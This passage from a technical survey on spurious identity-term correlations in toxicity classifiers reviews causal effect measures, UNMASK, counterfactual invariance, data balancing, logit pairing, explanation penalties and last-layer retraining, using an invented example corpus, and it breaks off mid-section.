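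The procedure begins with an ordinary bag-of-words classifier, from which they take the words with the largest weights. For each sentence containing such a word, they represent the five words on either side of it as a list of numbers, using BERT, and search for the most similar surroundings in a sentence that lacks the word. The word's *average treatment effect* is the average difference in label between the paired sentences:

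τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

Here s is one of the N sentences with the word w, s* is its closest match, and y is 1 for a toxic sentence and −1 for a harmless one. If the matches' labels followed the readers' judgments in the invented corpus exactly, only 3 of the 50 comments with "gay" would change label, for an effect of 0.12. With "idiot", 36 of 50 would change, for an effect of 1.44.

Real matches are much rougher, because the paired sentences also differ in other ways. Wang and Culotta therefore train a second classifier, which sorts words instead of sentences. It takes the treatment effect as one clue and adds others:

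- how similar the matches are, on average and for the five closest
- how similar the closest toxic and the closest harmless sentence are
- the treatment effect when closer matches count for more, or when only the five closest count
- the word's weight in the original classifier
- how the numbers for the original and matched sentences differ

The quality of the matches was especially informative. In the word classifier for film reviews, average similarity had a weight of 1.3, compared with 0.8 for the treatment effect.

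The researchers tested the method on 15,216 sentences from online comments and 6,774 tweets. Two annotators labelled 113 strongly toxic-looking words from the comments and 117 from the tweets as spurious or genuine. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that the word classifier ranks a random spurious word as more suspect than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.82 on the comments and 0.69 on the tweets. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, the two scores were 0.73 and 0.74, so labelled words from one source are of some use elsewhere.

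The words at the top of the method's lists are less reassuring. In the comments, it rated "idiot", "stupid" and "moron" as the most genuine, which is surely right. It rated "intelligence", "lifetime" and "narrative" among the most spurious, but also "parasites" and "lunatics", and in the tweets "pathetic". Wang and Culotta mark only "parasites" as an error, although many people would also take offence at "lunatics" and "pathetic". None of the spurious words they print for toxicity is an identity term, so the examples don't show how well the method separates "gay" from "idiot", the distinction that matters most here.

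They then deleted suspect words from the original classifier's vocabulary, starting with the most suspect, and tested it on sentences where a spurious word would be expected to mislead it. For toxicity, those are harmless sentences containing a word the classifier associates with abuse. Accuracy rose by as much as 20 per cent on the comments and 30 per cent on the tweets. Since all of these test sentences are harmless, any change that makes the classifier flag fewer sentences will look like an improvement. The harm from deleting words is easier to see in the sentiment experiments, where AUC fell by about 20 per cent on the sentences that the spurious words had helped the classifier get right.

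This tests the text, because the labels in the formula come from human raters, but it is only as good as those labels. If raters wrongly call harmless uses of a word toxic, as they may with an unfamiliar dialect, matching will make the word look causal. The researchers also split each comment into sentences and gave every sentence the comment's label, so a harmless sentence in an abusive comment counts as toxic. They checked 500 sentences from their book reviews and found 96.8 per cent labelled correctly, but opinion is probably more consistent within a review than abuse is within a comment.

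### The average effect on a score

Madhavan and Wadhawan (2024), in *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, calculate a treatment effect from a classifier's scores. They want to steer language models away from toxic text, and earlier attempts to do so had made models avoid mentioning some groups altogether, because the classifiers guiding them treated words such as "gay" and "female" as toxic. Their measure is

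ATE(w) = E_s [ f(s) − E_w′ [ f(s′) ] ]

where f is the classifier's score, s is a sentence containing the word w, and s′ is the same sentence with another word w′ in its place. A language model proposes the replacements. The inner average runs over these replacements and the outer one over all the sentences that contain the word, so the result is the mean fall in the score when the word goes.

For the two-word classifier from the invented corpus, the formula gives 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46 for "gay" and 0.90 − 0.14 = 0.76 for "idiot". The effect of "idiot" was twelve times that of "gay" in the readers' judgements, but here it is less than twice as large. The measure is working properly in both cases, because it tests the model, and this model relies heavily on both words.

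Madhavan and Wadhawan nevertheless prove that the effect of a spurious word can't exceed 0.25. The proof concerns one particular way of scoring. It gives each word the share p of its sentences that are toxic, and gives a sentence the score of its most toxic word. It also needs two assumptions:

1. The replacement word is less toxic than the most toxic word in the rest of the sentence.
2. Whenever a spurious word appears in a toxic sentence, the sentence contains another word that is more toxic still.

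By the second assumption, the spurious word never sets the score of a toxic sentence, so replacing it there doesn't change the score. Harmless sentences make up a share 1 − p of those containing the word, and replacing it can lower each one's score by at most p, the word's own score. The average fall across all sentences containing the word is therefore at most p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 0.25, when p is 0.5. For "gay" in the invented corpus, p is 0.60, so the limit is 0.24.

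The two-word classifier gave "gay" an effect of 0.46, far above that limit. The theorem doesn't apply to this classifier, because it doesn't score a sentence by its most toxic word and has no weight for "disgusting" or the other words that make the sentences toxic. The theorem also doesn't work in reverse. If "idiot" always appeared beside some worse insult, it would satisfy the second assumption too, and with p at 0.90 its effect could be no more than 0.09. A low effect is therefore consistent with a word being spurious but doesn't show that it is.

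Madhavan and Wadhawan tested five words ("female", "black", "gay", "hispanic" and "african") with seven classifiers on two datasets, one of tweets and one of comments on news articles. All 70 effects were below 0.22. The experiments included no insults, so they can't show whether insults would score higher, which would be good evidence that the measure separates the two kinds of word.

They also compare each effect with the classifier's ordinary prediction for the word and describe the gap as a reduction in bias. For "gay" in the news comments, logistic regression predicted 0.47 and the effect was 0.17. But an effect is a difference between two scores, so it will usually be smaller than either. On the tweets, one of the seven classifiers predicted 0.269 for all five words, which is presumably its score for any text without a word it recognises. Its effects ranged from 0.003 to 0.033. This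 classifier had hardly been using the words, so the apparent reduction came from subtracting the score it gives to text with no recognised words.

Madhavan and Wadhawan acknowledge that the measure reduces the problem without removing it, and that it depends on a toxicity classifier that may be biased. That dependence is a drawback for someone who wants to know whether a word is toxic, but not for someone auditing the classifier.

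### Searching for patterns without a word list

Both methods need a set of words to test, and neither can test a pattern such as "mentions any religion". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose such patterns, then checks which of them a classifier uses. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to CivilComments, a benchmark with about 269,000 training comments, made from the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues describe.

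GPT-4o reads 5,000 training comments in small batches, without their labels, and looks for surface features that recur. It writes each feature as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for instance by checking for words from a given list. This makes the pattern exact and lets the researchers run it on the whole dataset. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches its description. On CivilComments, this produced 1,695 candidates. Removing faulty code and duplicates left 223.

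The researchers then compute an odds ratio for each pattern, which is the odds of a toxic label among comments with the pattern divided by the odds among comments without it. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test that allows for the large number of patterns tried, first in one part of the data and then again in another. They rank the remaining patterns by odds ratio, frequency and precision, and keep the top ten.

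At this point the patterns are still only correlations. The researchers first check whether the classifier flags harmless comments unusually often when they contain a given pattern. GPT-4o then rewrites comments to remove the pattern without changing their correct label, under instructions not to simply swap in a synonym. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new version without being shown the expected label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The classifier then scores both versions. If its probability of "toxic" falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, the researchers count the pattern as one that the classifier exploits.

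A human reviewer read 50 of the accepted edits to comments and agreed that 49 had kept their label, so the edits seem good enough for the purpose. BERT exploited all ten patterns:

| Pattern | Change in BERT's probability of "toxic", in points |
|---|---|
| Derogatory terms, such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 |
| Terms to do with racism or supremacy | −49.5 |
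| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 |
| Social issues, such as racism and sexism | −48.3 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 |
| Interjections | −24.3 |

These figures exaggerate the effect of each pattern, because the edits removed every pattern in a comment at once. A comment with both "muslim" and "idiot" lost both words, and the whole fall counted toward each pattern. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer had a clear effect on BERT, but the other nine patterns still did.

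The model check is worth doing because a model does not always rely on a correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns there, but RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on only six, although both were trained on the same examples for the task. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no clear effect on either model, although the test had only 27 usable edits. On toxicity, RoBERTa relied on all ten patterns.

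Six of the ten toxicity patterns contain group names, and together they cover six of the eight groups that CivilComments tracks, all but men and women. When the researchers ranked single words by pointwise mutual information, the ten most predictive words were all insults, and none named a group. A ranking of single words can therefore miss the problem. Each group name may be too rare or too weakly associated with toxicity to rank near the top, while a pattern that pools many names is easy to detect.

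### Retraining on what UNMASK found

The patterns also serve to repair the classifier. The code for each one divides comments into four groups, toxic and harmless comments with and without the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava drew equal numbers from the four groups and retrained only the classifier's last layer on the result. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever of 16 groups the classifier handles worst, where each group is the toxic or the harmless comments that mention one of the eight identities. To see whether the elaborate search was necessary, they repeated the retraining with patterns from simpler methods:

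| Source of the patterns | Worst-group accuracy of BERT | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none (no retraining) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| the ten most predictive single words | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o's proposals without the filters | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| single words that passed UNMASK's statistics | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

UNMASK did best, slightly exceeding the 70.1 per cent that other researchers had reported for the same kind of retraining with hand-labelled groups. RoBERTa improved even more, from 55.7 to 72.1 per cent. No one had to label which comments mention which group.

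But 9 of BERT's 13 points also came from filtered single words, and almost 6 came from a list with no group names on it. One reason may be that the retraining data contained as many toxic comments as harmless ones, which tends to make any classifier flag more comments. BERT's weakest group at the start was toxic comments mentioning Christians, of which it missed about 41 per cent. So the 13-point gain began with toxic comments that the classifier had missed, not with harmless comments that it had flagged. Worst-group accuracy is a reasonable overall target, but improving it doesn't prove that a method has identified the right patterns.

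Checking whether the classifier exploits each pattern added little to this result. Interjections were the one pattern that failed the stricter test, and leaving them out raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7 to 71.8 per cent, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

The ranking reversed under another debiasing method, product of experts. This method trains a weak model on the patterns alone and combines it with the main model, so that training rewards the main model less for learning those patterns. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0 per cent with UNMASK's patterns, against 69.3 with the ten single words. For all eight identities, UNMASK's patterns made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic ones, by up to 5.9, compared with the average of the simpler searches. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute both differences to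 stronger suppression of the link between identity and toxicity.

### An insult on the list of spurious patterns

Derogatory terms have the largest effect of any pattern in UNMASK's list of spurious correlations. They are an odd entry because they include "idiot", a word that causes toxicity labels.

Ravuru and Srivastava count any attribute as spuriously correlated if its presence changes the probability of a label, which covers insults as well as group names. The instructions given to GPT-4o are narrower, since they exclude anything logically necessary for the classification. They don't exclude insults, though, because many toxic comments contain none. But a word that isn't necessary for toxicity in general can still be what makes a particular comment toxic, as "idiot" was in 36 of the 45 toxic comments containing it in the invented corpus.

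The edits can't correct the mistake, because they hold the label fixed. Replacing "idiot" usually removes the toxicity, which is the evidence that the word is causal, but GPT-4o is instructed to keep the comment abusive, perhaps by turning "you idiot" into "nobody should ever let you near a keyboard". If the classifier's score then drops sharply, it has failed to recognise abuse without a familiar insult, a weakness Davidson and colleagues also saw in their classifier. The remedy is to train on more abuse of that sort, whereas fixing the "muslim" association means weakening the cue. Part of the drop may also be justified, since a rewritten comment can still be toxic but milder than the original.

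An experiment on film reviews was meant to show that the check clears words that belong to the task. UNMASK found patterns made of words such as "terrible" and "superb", with odds ratios averaging about 5. After edits that removed these words but preserved the opinion, BERT's predictions moved by less than one point on average, and none of the patterns counted as exploited. Ravuru and Srivastava say this is the right outcome, because a sentiment classifier is supposed to measure words of praise and complaint. By the same reasoning, the check should have cleared "idiot", but derogatory terms had the largest effect of all. A better explanation is that BERT recognises a bad review in many different wordings but recognises abuse in fewer. The check measures how well a classifier handles the rewritten text, not whether the removed word was a legitimate clue.

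The error carries over into the retraining, where derogatory terms appear equally often in the toxic and harmless comments drawn for that pattern. This balance is desirable for "muslim", but for "idiot" it teaches the classifier to rely less on one of its best clues. Worst-group accuracy may not reveal the damage, because all 16 groups consist of comments that mention an identity, which excludes plain insults to other commenters. There were only ten patterns, so a person could have read them and removed that one before the retraining.

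UNMASK's editing process could also be adapted to estimate a word's probability of necessity directly. GPT-4o would remove only that word, without having to preserve the label, and human readers would judge the edited comments. The share of toxic comments that became harmless would be the estimate. A full run on sentence pairs cost about 10 dollars in language model fees, so the readers would be the main expense.

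### What replacement can't settle

Testing a model can measure how much a group of words affects its toxicity predictions, but a person still has to decide whether that effect is, in Ghosh and colleagues' terms, desirable. Removing terms for sexual orientation lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 49 points, and removing derogatory terms lowered it by 67. The two kinds of pattern appear next to each other when ranked by effect, as they did when ranked by frequency.

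Even as a measure of what the model does, the result of replacing a word depends on the replacement. Suppose a language model fills the gap in "___ are ruining this country" with the name of another group that people often attack. The classifier may give both versions a high score, so the original name will seem to have no effect even though the classifier relies on both names. A blank or a mask avoids this problem but creates text unlike anything people write. In the masking experiment on the Davidson and colleagues tweet dataset, hiding "the" flipped 12.7 per cent of predictions and hiding "is" flipped 12.5 per cent. The classifier may have learned something odd about those words, or the gaps themselves may have changed its predictions.

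Single words can also be the wrong unit to examine. In the same experiment, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* lists "white" and "trash" among the words that most influenced the model's errors and treats both as artefacts. Much of that influence probably comes from the phrase "white trash", which is an insult. If so, masking "white" would remove half of an insult in some tweets and a plain description in others, and the 33.3 per cent figure combines both cases. Patterns written as code can capture phrases, but not tone, topic or sarcasm. Ravuru and Srivastava list style and topic among the things that UNMASK can't find. They add that rewriting a sentence to change one thing always changes something else about it.

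Even when a word is correctly identified as a cause of toxicity labels, a classifier can still make mistakes if it treats the word as toxic in every context. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) tested models that detect sexism and hate speech after training them on pairs of original and minimally edited texts, a common way to teach a model which words matter. These models wrongly flagged more harmless uses of identity and gendered terms than models trained on the original texts alone. The effect was strongest when the edits changed the words at the core of sexism or hate speech, and a more varied set of edits reduced it. Such training probably teaches a model to react to core words regardless of context.

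Human judgement of the words also has limits. The two annotators who sorted words for Wang and Culotta agreed about 96 per cent of the time, which is high for a task that takes little effort, and differed mainly when one of them didn't know a piece of slang or an abbreviation. But they labelled each word "spurious" or "genuine" on its own. The words that the tweet classifier rated most genuine included slurs that some members of the targeted groups use among themselves, and labels for isolated words can't record that use.

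## Which fixes suit words that are only correlated with toxicity?

Once people have judged that a word such as "gay" doesn't make texts toxic, it is easy to say how a repaired classifier should behave. If someone replaces the word with the name of another group, the score should stay the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this property *counterfactual invariance*. They write Z for whatever should not affect the prediction, here the group a comment mentions, and X(z) for the comment as it would read if Z had the value z and nothing else had changed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

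f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Requiring a model's prediction to stay the same when a word is changed makes sense only where readers' judgement would also stay the same. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, likewise argues that the correlations worth removing involve words that predict the label but could be changed without changing the label, and that finding them takes knowledge of the subject.

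One way to make a classifier invariant is to write altered copies of the texts and train on them. Another is to penalise it for departing from a statistical pattern that every invariant classifier shows. Veitch and colleagues derive two such patterns, and which one applies depends on how Z and the label came to be linked. Toxicity labels resemble the "helpful" votes on product reviews in their examples, because people give both after reading the text. For such labels, if a common cause links Z and the label, an invariant classifier's scores have the same distribution for texts that mention the group as for texts that don't. If the way the data were selected links them, the distributions match only among texts with the same label.

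"Gay" is correlated with toxicity because attackers name their targets and because collectors added comments from blocked users. In the invented corpus, 60 per cent of the comments with "gay" are toxic, compared with 18 per cent of the rest, so a classifier forced to give both groups the same overall distribution of scores would have to miss abuse of gay people or flag harmless comments about other things. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards useful information when the rest of the text also varies with Z, as it does when a hostile writer adds "disgusting". Requiring the distributions to match only among comments with the same label avoids this problem.

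They tested both penalties on product reviews and sentence pairs, but not on toxicity. In some of the reviews, they planted a cue by replacing "the" with a nonsense word. When they switched the cue, the model with the penalty suited to those data changed 1.4 per cent of its predictions, while the best model with the other penalty changed 2.8 per cent and was less accurate. On real reviews, the unsuitable penalty could make a model more sensitive to changes that should not have affected its predictions.

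### Adding harmless examples

The most direct fix is to train the classifier on more harmless texts that contain the word. Dixon and colleagues did this for the identity terms that were most disproportionately used in abusive comments in their Wikipedia data. For each term, they added harmless passages until texts containing it were toxic at the same rate as the whole collection. They balanced short and long texts separately because their network was sensitive to length.

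This took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles. The published word frequencies imply that "gay" alone needed about 3,200 of them to offset some 370 toxic comments. The researchers assumed that all the passages were harmless, and when they had 1,000 of them labelled, 99.5 per cent were harmless.

They compared the result with the original classifier and with a control to which they had added 4,620 random passages, training each version ten times. They tested the classifiers on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". They measured how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate and added up the differences. This total fell by 29 per cent with the balanced passages and rose by 5 per cent with the random ones, so the improvement came from the balance, not the extra text. The corresponding total for false negatives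 fell by 16 per cent. On ordinary comments, the AUC hardly changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

A fall of 29 per cent leaves most of the disparity in place. One reason may be that encyclopaedia articles are written differently from comments, so the network could learn that "gay" is harmless in formal prose but still treat it as a sign of toxicity in a short post.

Balancing also relies on the classifier having weights for other words that indicate toxicity. In the invented corpus, adding 166 harmless comments containing "gay" would lower the toxic share among comments with the word to 14 per cent, the same as for comments with neither word. The weight of "gay" would fall from 2.23 to zero, and the two-word classifier would pass every harmless comment containing it. But it would also pass all 30 toxic comments containing "gay", because it has no weight for "disgusting". A real classifier has weights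 for such words, but it needs enough examples of them to learn those weights accurately.

### Hiding, swapping and pairing

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* compares three methods that act directly on identity terms. The researchers trained neural networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, applied the methods to 35 identity terms, and held back 12 others for testing.

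- *Blindness* replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the classifier can tell that a comment names a group but not which one.
- *Counterfactual augmentation* adds copies of the training comments with the terms swapped, and gives each copy the label of its original.
- *Counterfactual logit pairing* penalises the classifier during training for scoring a comment and its swapped copy differently.

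A logit is the raw number that the classifier turns into a score between 0 and 1, like the sum *s* in the bag-of-words model. The third method minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here J is the ordinary penalty for disagreeing with the label y, g(x) is the logit, x′ is a copy of the comment with randomly chosen replacement terms, E is the average over such copies, and λ sets how much the second part counts. The untreated classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. Those scores correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so this pair would add 7.8λ to the total, and training can reduce that amount only by bringing the two logits closer together.

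To test the methods, the researchers took comments of at most ten words from another forum, swapped the terms in them, and measured the average change in score, which they call the gap:

| Method | Gap, harmless comments | Gap, toxic comments | Gap, harmless comments, held-back terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
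| blindness | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness replaces all the identity terms with the same placeholder, so the gap between the two sentences' scores is zero. But the placeholder takes on the terms' combined association with toxicity. At a threshold of 0.5, the sentence about gay people is still wrongly flagged, and now the one about straight people is too. Pairing gave both sentences 0.14, so neither is flagged. Counterfactual invariance only requires the two scores to be equal, so anyone checking a repair also has to check whether they are right.

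Augmentation did surprisingly little, and on harmless sentences made from templates, the gap grew from 0.180 to 0.226. Each copy keeps the original's label, so a toxic comment about gay people produces a toxic comment about another group. This spreads the association without removing it. Training also doesn't explicitly reward equal scores.

None of the methods helped much with terms held back from training. "Christian" was one of these, and under blindness "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16 while the same sentence about Muslims or Jews scored 0.61. The quality of the list therefore matters a great deal. Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) tried to lengthen it automatically in *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*. They used word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, to find more pairs of terms to swap, and they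 report smaller gaps on two tasks.

Among comments that mention a group, the methods that closed the gap passed more harmless comments but also missed more toxic ones. This barely affected the overall AUC, which was between 0.962 and 0.964 for all versions of the classifier, because few comments mention a group. Pairing with λ = 5 reduced the average difference between terms in the share of harmless comments passed from 0.084 to 0.041, but increased the difference in the share of toxic comments caught from 0.082 to 0.112.

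A classifier's scores can barely change when one group is swapped for another in a comment, yet the classifier can still make more mistakes about one of the groups. This is because error rates are measured on different comments for each group, and those comments differ in many words besides the ones swapped. For *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues trained BERT on forum comments that mention Black or white people. Adding swapped copies reduced the average effect of a swap from 3.2 percentage points to 0.5, a much better result than in the earlier experiment, perhaps because there were only two groups to swap. But the difference between the two groups' false positive rates rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the difference between their false negative rates rose from 10.0 to 18.5. None of the six debiasing methods the researchers tried on BERT improved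 every measure for race, gender and religion.

### When the name is part of the offence

The sentence "___ are vermin" is hateful when the blank is filled with the name of a people and harmless when it is filled with "rats". A classifier that ignored the word in the blank would have to score both the same. This is the main objection to making scores independent of identity terms, but it applies to some methods more than others. Replacing one people with another leaves the sentence hateful, so both versions should get the same score. A classifier can also ignore which people is named and still use the fact that the sentence is about a people, whereas deleting the name removes that information.

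Swapping one group's name for another causes problems when the offence depends on which group the text names. A sneer about moneylending draws on an old stereotype when it is aimed at Jews but makes little sense when it is aimed at Canadians. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* uses the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for such pairs, which include "That's so gay" and "That's so straight".

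The researchers expected these pairs to be less common among harmless comments, because most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless. When a comment is toxic only because it applies a stereotype to one group, swapping the group will almost always make it harmless, so requiring equal scores would almost always be wrong. They therefore trained another version with the pairing penalty applied only to harmless comments, hoping that the classifier could still distinguish between groups in toxic ones.

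Restricting the penalty to harmless comments made little difference. With λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, compared with 0.010 when the penalty applied to all comments. The gap fell because the penalty makes the network represent identity terms such as "gay" and "straight" in nearly the same way, so it can hardly distinguish them in any comment, toxic or harmless. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. The average similarity between identity terms was 0.25 in the untreated network. With λ = 5, it rose to 0.87 when the penalty covered all comments and to 0.81 when it covered only the harmless ones.

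In an error analysis of toxic comments with identity terms, the untreated classifier caught 83 that the λ = 5 version missed, while the λ = 5 version caught 20 that the untreated one missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric counterfactuals, so the objection accounts for about a third of the lost detections. The other 56 would presumably have been just as toxic about another group, so the classifier had become worse at recognising abuse in general.

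The rule of sparing toxic comments can also fail in the other direction, because a harmless comment that mentions "black power" can become toxic when a swap turns the phrase into "white power". The researchers call for better ways to recognise asymmetric pairs and more study of methods that enforce equality on only some pairs. Sorting the pairs by hand would identify the asymmetric ones, but the network might still merge the terms.

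### Penalising the weight of group names

Kennedy and colleagues found a way to weaken group names that leaves the classifier more room to use them in context. Their method relies on *explanations*, which here are numbers that estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. The explanation φ(w) is the measure that had shown how heavily BERT relied on group names: the average fall in the raw hate score when they mask the word among varied neighbouring words. During training, they minimise

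L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

where L′ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over the group names in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Varying the neighbouring words helps with a sentence like "Muslims are vermin". A simpler version of the method masks only the name and penalises the resulting difference in score, which pushes the sentence towards the same score as "___ are vermin". When the neighbours vary, the penalty only pushes the average effect of "Muslims" towards zero, so the score can still depend on the combination of "Muslims" with "vermin". Kennedy and colleagues suggest that this may explain why their method detected hate speech better than deleting the names did.

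They trained BERT on the Gab posts and counted how many of the 12,500 *New York Times* articles it passed as harmless. The figures are averages over ten training runs:

| Treatment of group names | Hateful posts caught | F1 on Gab | Articles passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.8% | 67.9 | 77.8% |
| deleted from all texts | 60.1% | 63.4 | 89.8% |
| simpler penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.7% | 64.1 | 89.4% |
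| penalty with varied neighbours, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.5 | 83.2% |
| penalty with varied neighbours, α = 1 | 69.4% | 66.7 | 90.1% |

Deleting the names more than halved the false positives on news articles, but it raised the share of hateful posts that the classifier missed from 33 to about 40 per cent. The stronger penalty reduced false positives by as much without causing the classifier to miss more hateful posts. F1 varied by about three points between runs of the same untreated model, so the small differences in F1 prove little. The drop in false positives from 22 to 10 per cent is too large to be explained by such variation.

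When trained on Stormfront posts, the untreated BERT already passed 92 per cent of the articles. The stronger penalty raised this to 95 per cent and left F1 almost unchanged. There was less to gain because the untreated model had relied less on group names.

The penalty also changed which other words mattered to the Gab classifier. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by importance, while "infection" rose 2,556 places and "poisoned" rose 357. Both words that rose appear in dehumanising descriptions of people, so the model seems to have replaced the names of targets with better evidence. But "stayed", which has no obvious connection to hate, rose 5,606 places.

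Wang and colleagues tested penalties based on many other kinds of explanation. They left out texts that referred to groups with slurs, reasoning that a slur can be fair evidence of toxicity. The penalties consistently narrowed the gaps between groups' false negative rates, usually with little loss of accuracy. Results on the other fairness measures were more mixed. An earlier study had found such penalties much less useful. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how they chose the penalty's strength. They considered both fairness and accuracy, while the earlier researchers considered only accuracy.

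Explanations were much less useful for choosing between finished models. Ranking models by how heavily their explanations weighted group names was less reliable than swapping the names in a sample of comments and measuring the change in score. Training a model against an explanation can also make that explanation a less reliable test for bias. After the researchers penalised attention, a measure of which words a network draws on as it processes a text, explanations based on attention became much worse at revealing biased predictions, but those based on masking words still worked. Auditors should therefore test a repaired classifier with a different method from the one its developers used in training.

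### Retraining only the last layer

The methods discussed so far retrain the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that this is often unnecessary, because a network that relies on the wrong feature has usually learned the right one too. The last layer of a classifier works much like the bag-of-words model, but it adds up features the earlier layers have computed instead of single words. If those features include both "names a group" and "describes people as vermin", the problem may be only the weights the last layer gives them.

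Their first evidence comes from photographs of birds. The researchers trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds using images in which 95 per cent of the birds appeared against the matching background. The network was right 73.8 per cent of the time on the kind of image it handled worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, this rose to 93.7 per cent, close to the 94.7 per cent of a network trained on balanced images. The first network had learned to recognise the birds but was giving the backgrounds too much weight.

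The repair has three steps:

1. Train the network on all the data in the usual way.
2. Take a smaller labelled set and cut it down so that every combination of group and label is equally common.
3. Discard the last layer and train a new one on the balanced set.

In the balanced set, comments that mention Muslims are as likely to be toxic as those that don't, so giving weight to the mention would not improve the new layer's predictions. Insults still correlate with the toxic label in comments about every group, so the new layer can keep using them. The method therefore suits words that are only correlated with toxicity.

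On CivilComments, Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 55.6 to 70.1 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 92.1 to 87.2 per cent, or about five more errors per hundred comments. In their comparison, Just Train Twice, which is designed to find the neglected examples and uses group labels only to choose its settings, reached 69.3 per cent on the worst group and 91.1 per cent on average. Last-layer retraining therefore has no clear advantage in accuracy here. Its main attraction is that it takes only minutes on a single processor. It requires knowing which comments mention which group, a requirement that UNMASK removed by finding the patterns automatically.

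A new last layer can only use what the earlier layers pass on. In tests on artificial images, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network could fail to retain the right feature if the wrong one was much simpler and predicted the label perfectly. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) that networks sometimes discard useful features before the last layer, and that a classifier trained on features from all the layers does better on the worst group. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert conclude from medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) that retraining the last layer can improve accuracy on the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Group names never predict toxicity perfectly, so the extreme case from the artificial images seems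 unlikely in toxicity detection.

### Group names as evidence of harmlessness

Debiasing can overcorrect, so that a classifier treats identity terms as signs that a text is harmless. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, compared an ordinary BERT toxicity classifier with one whose developers had tried to remove its bias against identity terms. They replaced each model's last layer with one that used only a few features, to inspect the words that activated each feature. In the ordinary model, 27 per cent of the words displayed for features that signalled toxicity concerned nationalities, religions or sexual identities. In the debiased model, no such words appeared for those features, but they made up 43 per cent of the words displayed for features that signalled harmlessness.

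The researchers then added the word "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the debiased model had correctly flagged. The model now classified 74.4 per cent of them as harmless, compared with 62.2 per cent when it used its original last layer. The three sentences they print had scores of 0.51 or 0.52 before the change and lost only 0.03 to 0.06, which was enough to take them below the threshold. If many of the other sentences were also borderline, the percentages overstate the word's effect. Even so, the error is serious for a toxicity classifier, because people who attack a group usually name it, and here naming a group made the attack look less toxic.

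In the invented corpus, too many harmless examples can easily produce this result. Adding 166 harmless comments with "gay" brought its weight to zero, but adding 400 would bring it to −0.81. A comment containing both "gay" and "idiot" would then score 0.80, while one containing only "idiot" would score 0.90. Readers, however, don't find an insult milder because it mentions gay people. Collecting comments at their natural frequency doesn't prevent the problem, because on a platform where almost every mention of gay people is friendly, a negative weight may fit the data best. A test set with only harmless texts, such as the *New York Times* articles, can't detect it, so testers also need to insert group names into toxic texts and check that the scores don't fall.

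### Correlations that survive reweighting

Researchers can also balance a dataset without adding text, by giving some examples more weight during training. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried this on a large scale for two tasks in which no single word should give away the answer: deciding how one sentence relates to another, and deciding whether two questions are duplicates. But in one dataset of sentence pairs, 2,368 pairs containing "nobody" had the label "contradiction" and only 13 had one of the other two labels.

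Researchers calculated weights that would spread the labels as evenly as possible for every word that occurred at least 100 times (about 4,000 words in a typical dataset). This reduced the average imbalance in three of the four datasets. They then trained new models on those three and compared their accuracy on examples where a word appeared with its usual label and examples where it did not. A model that ignored the correlations should do equally well on both.

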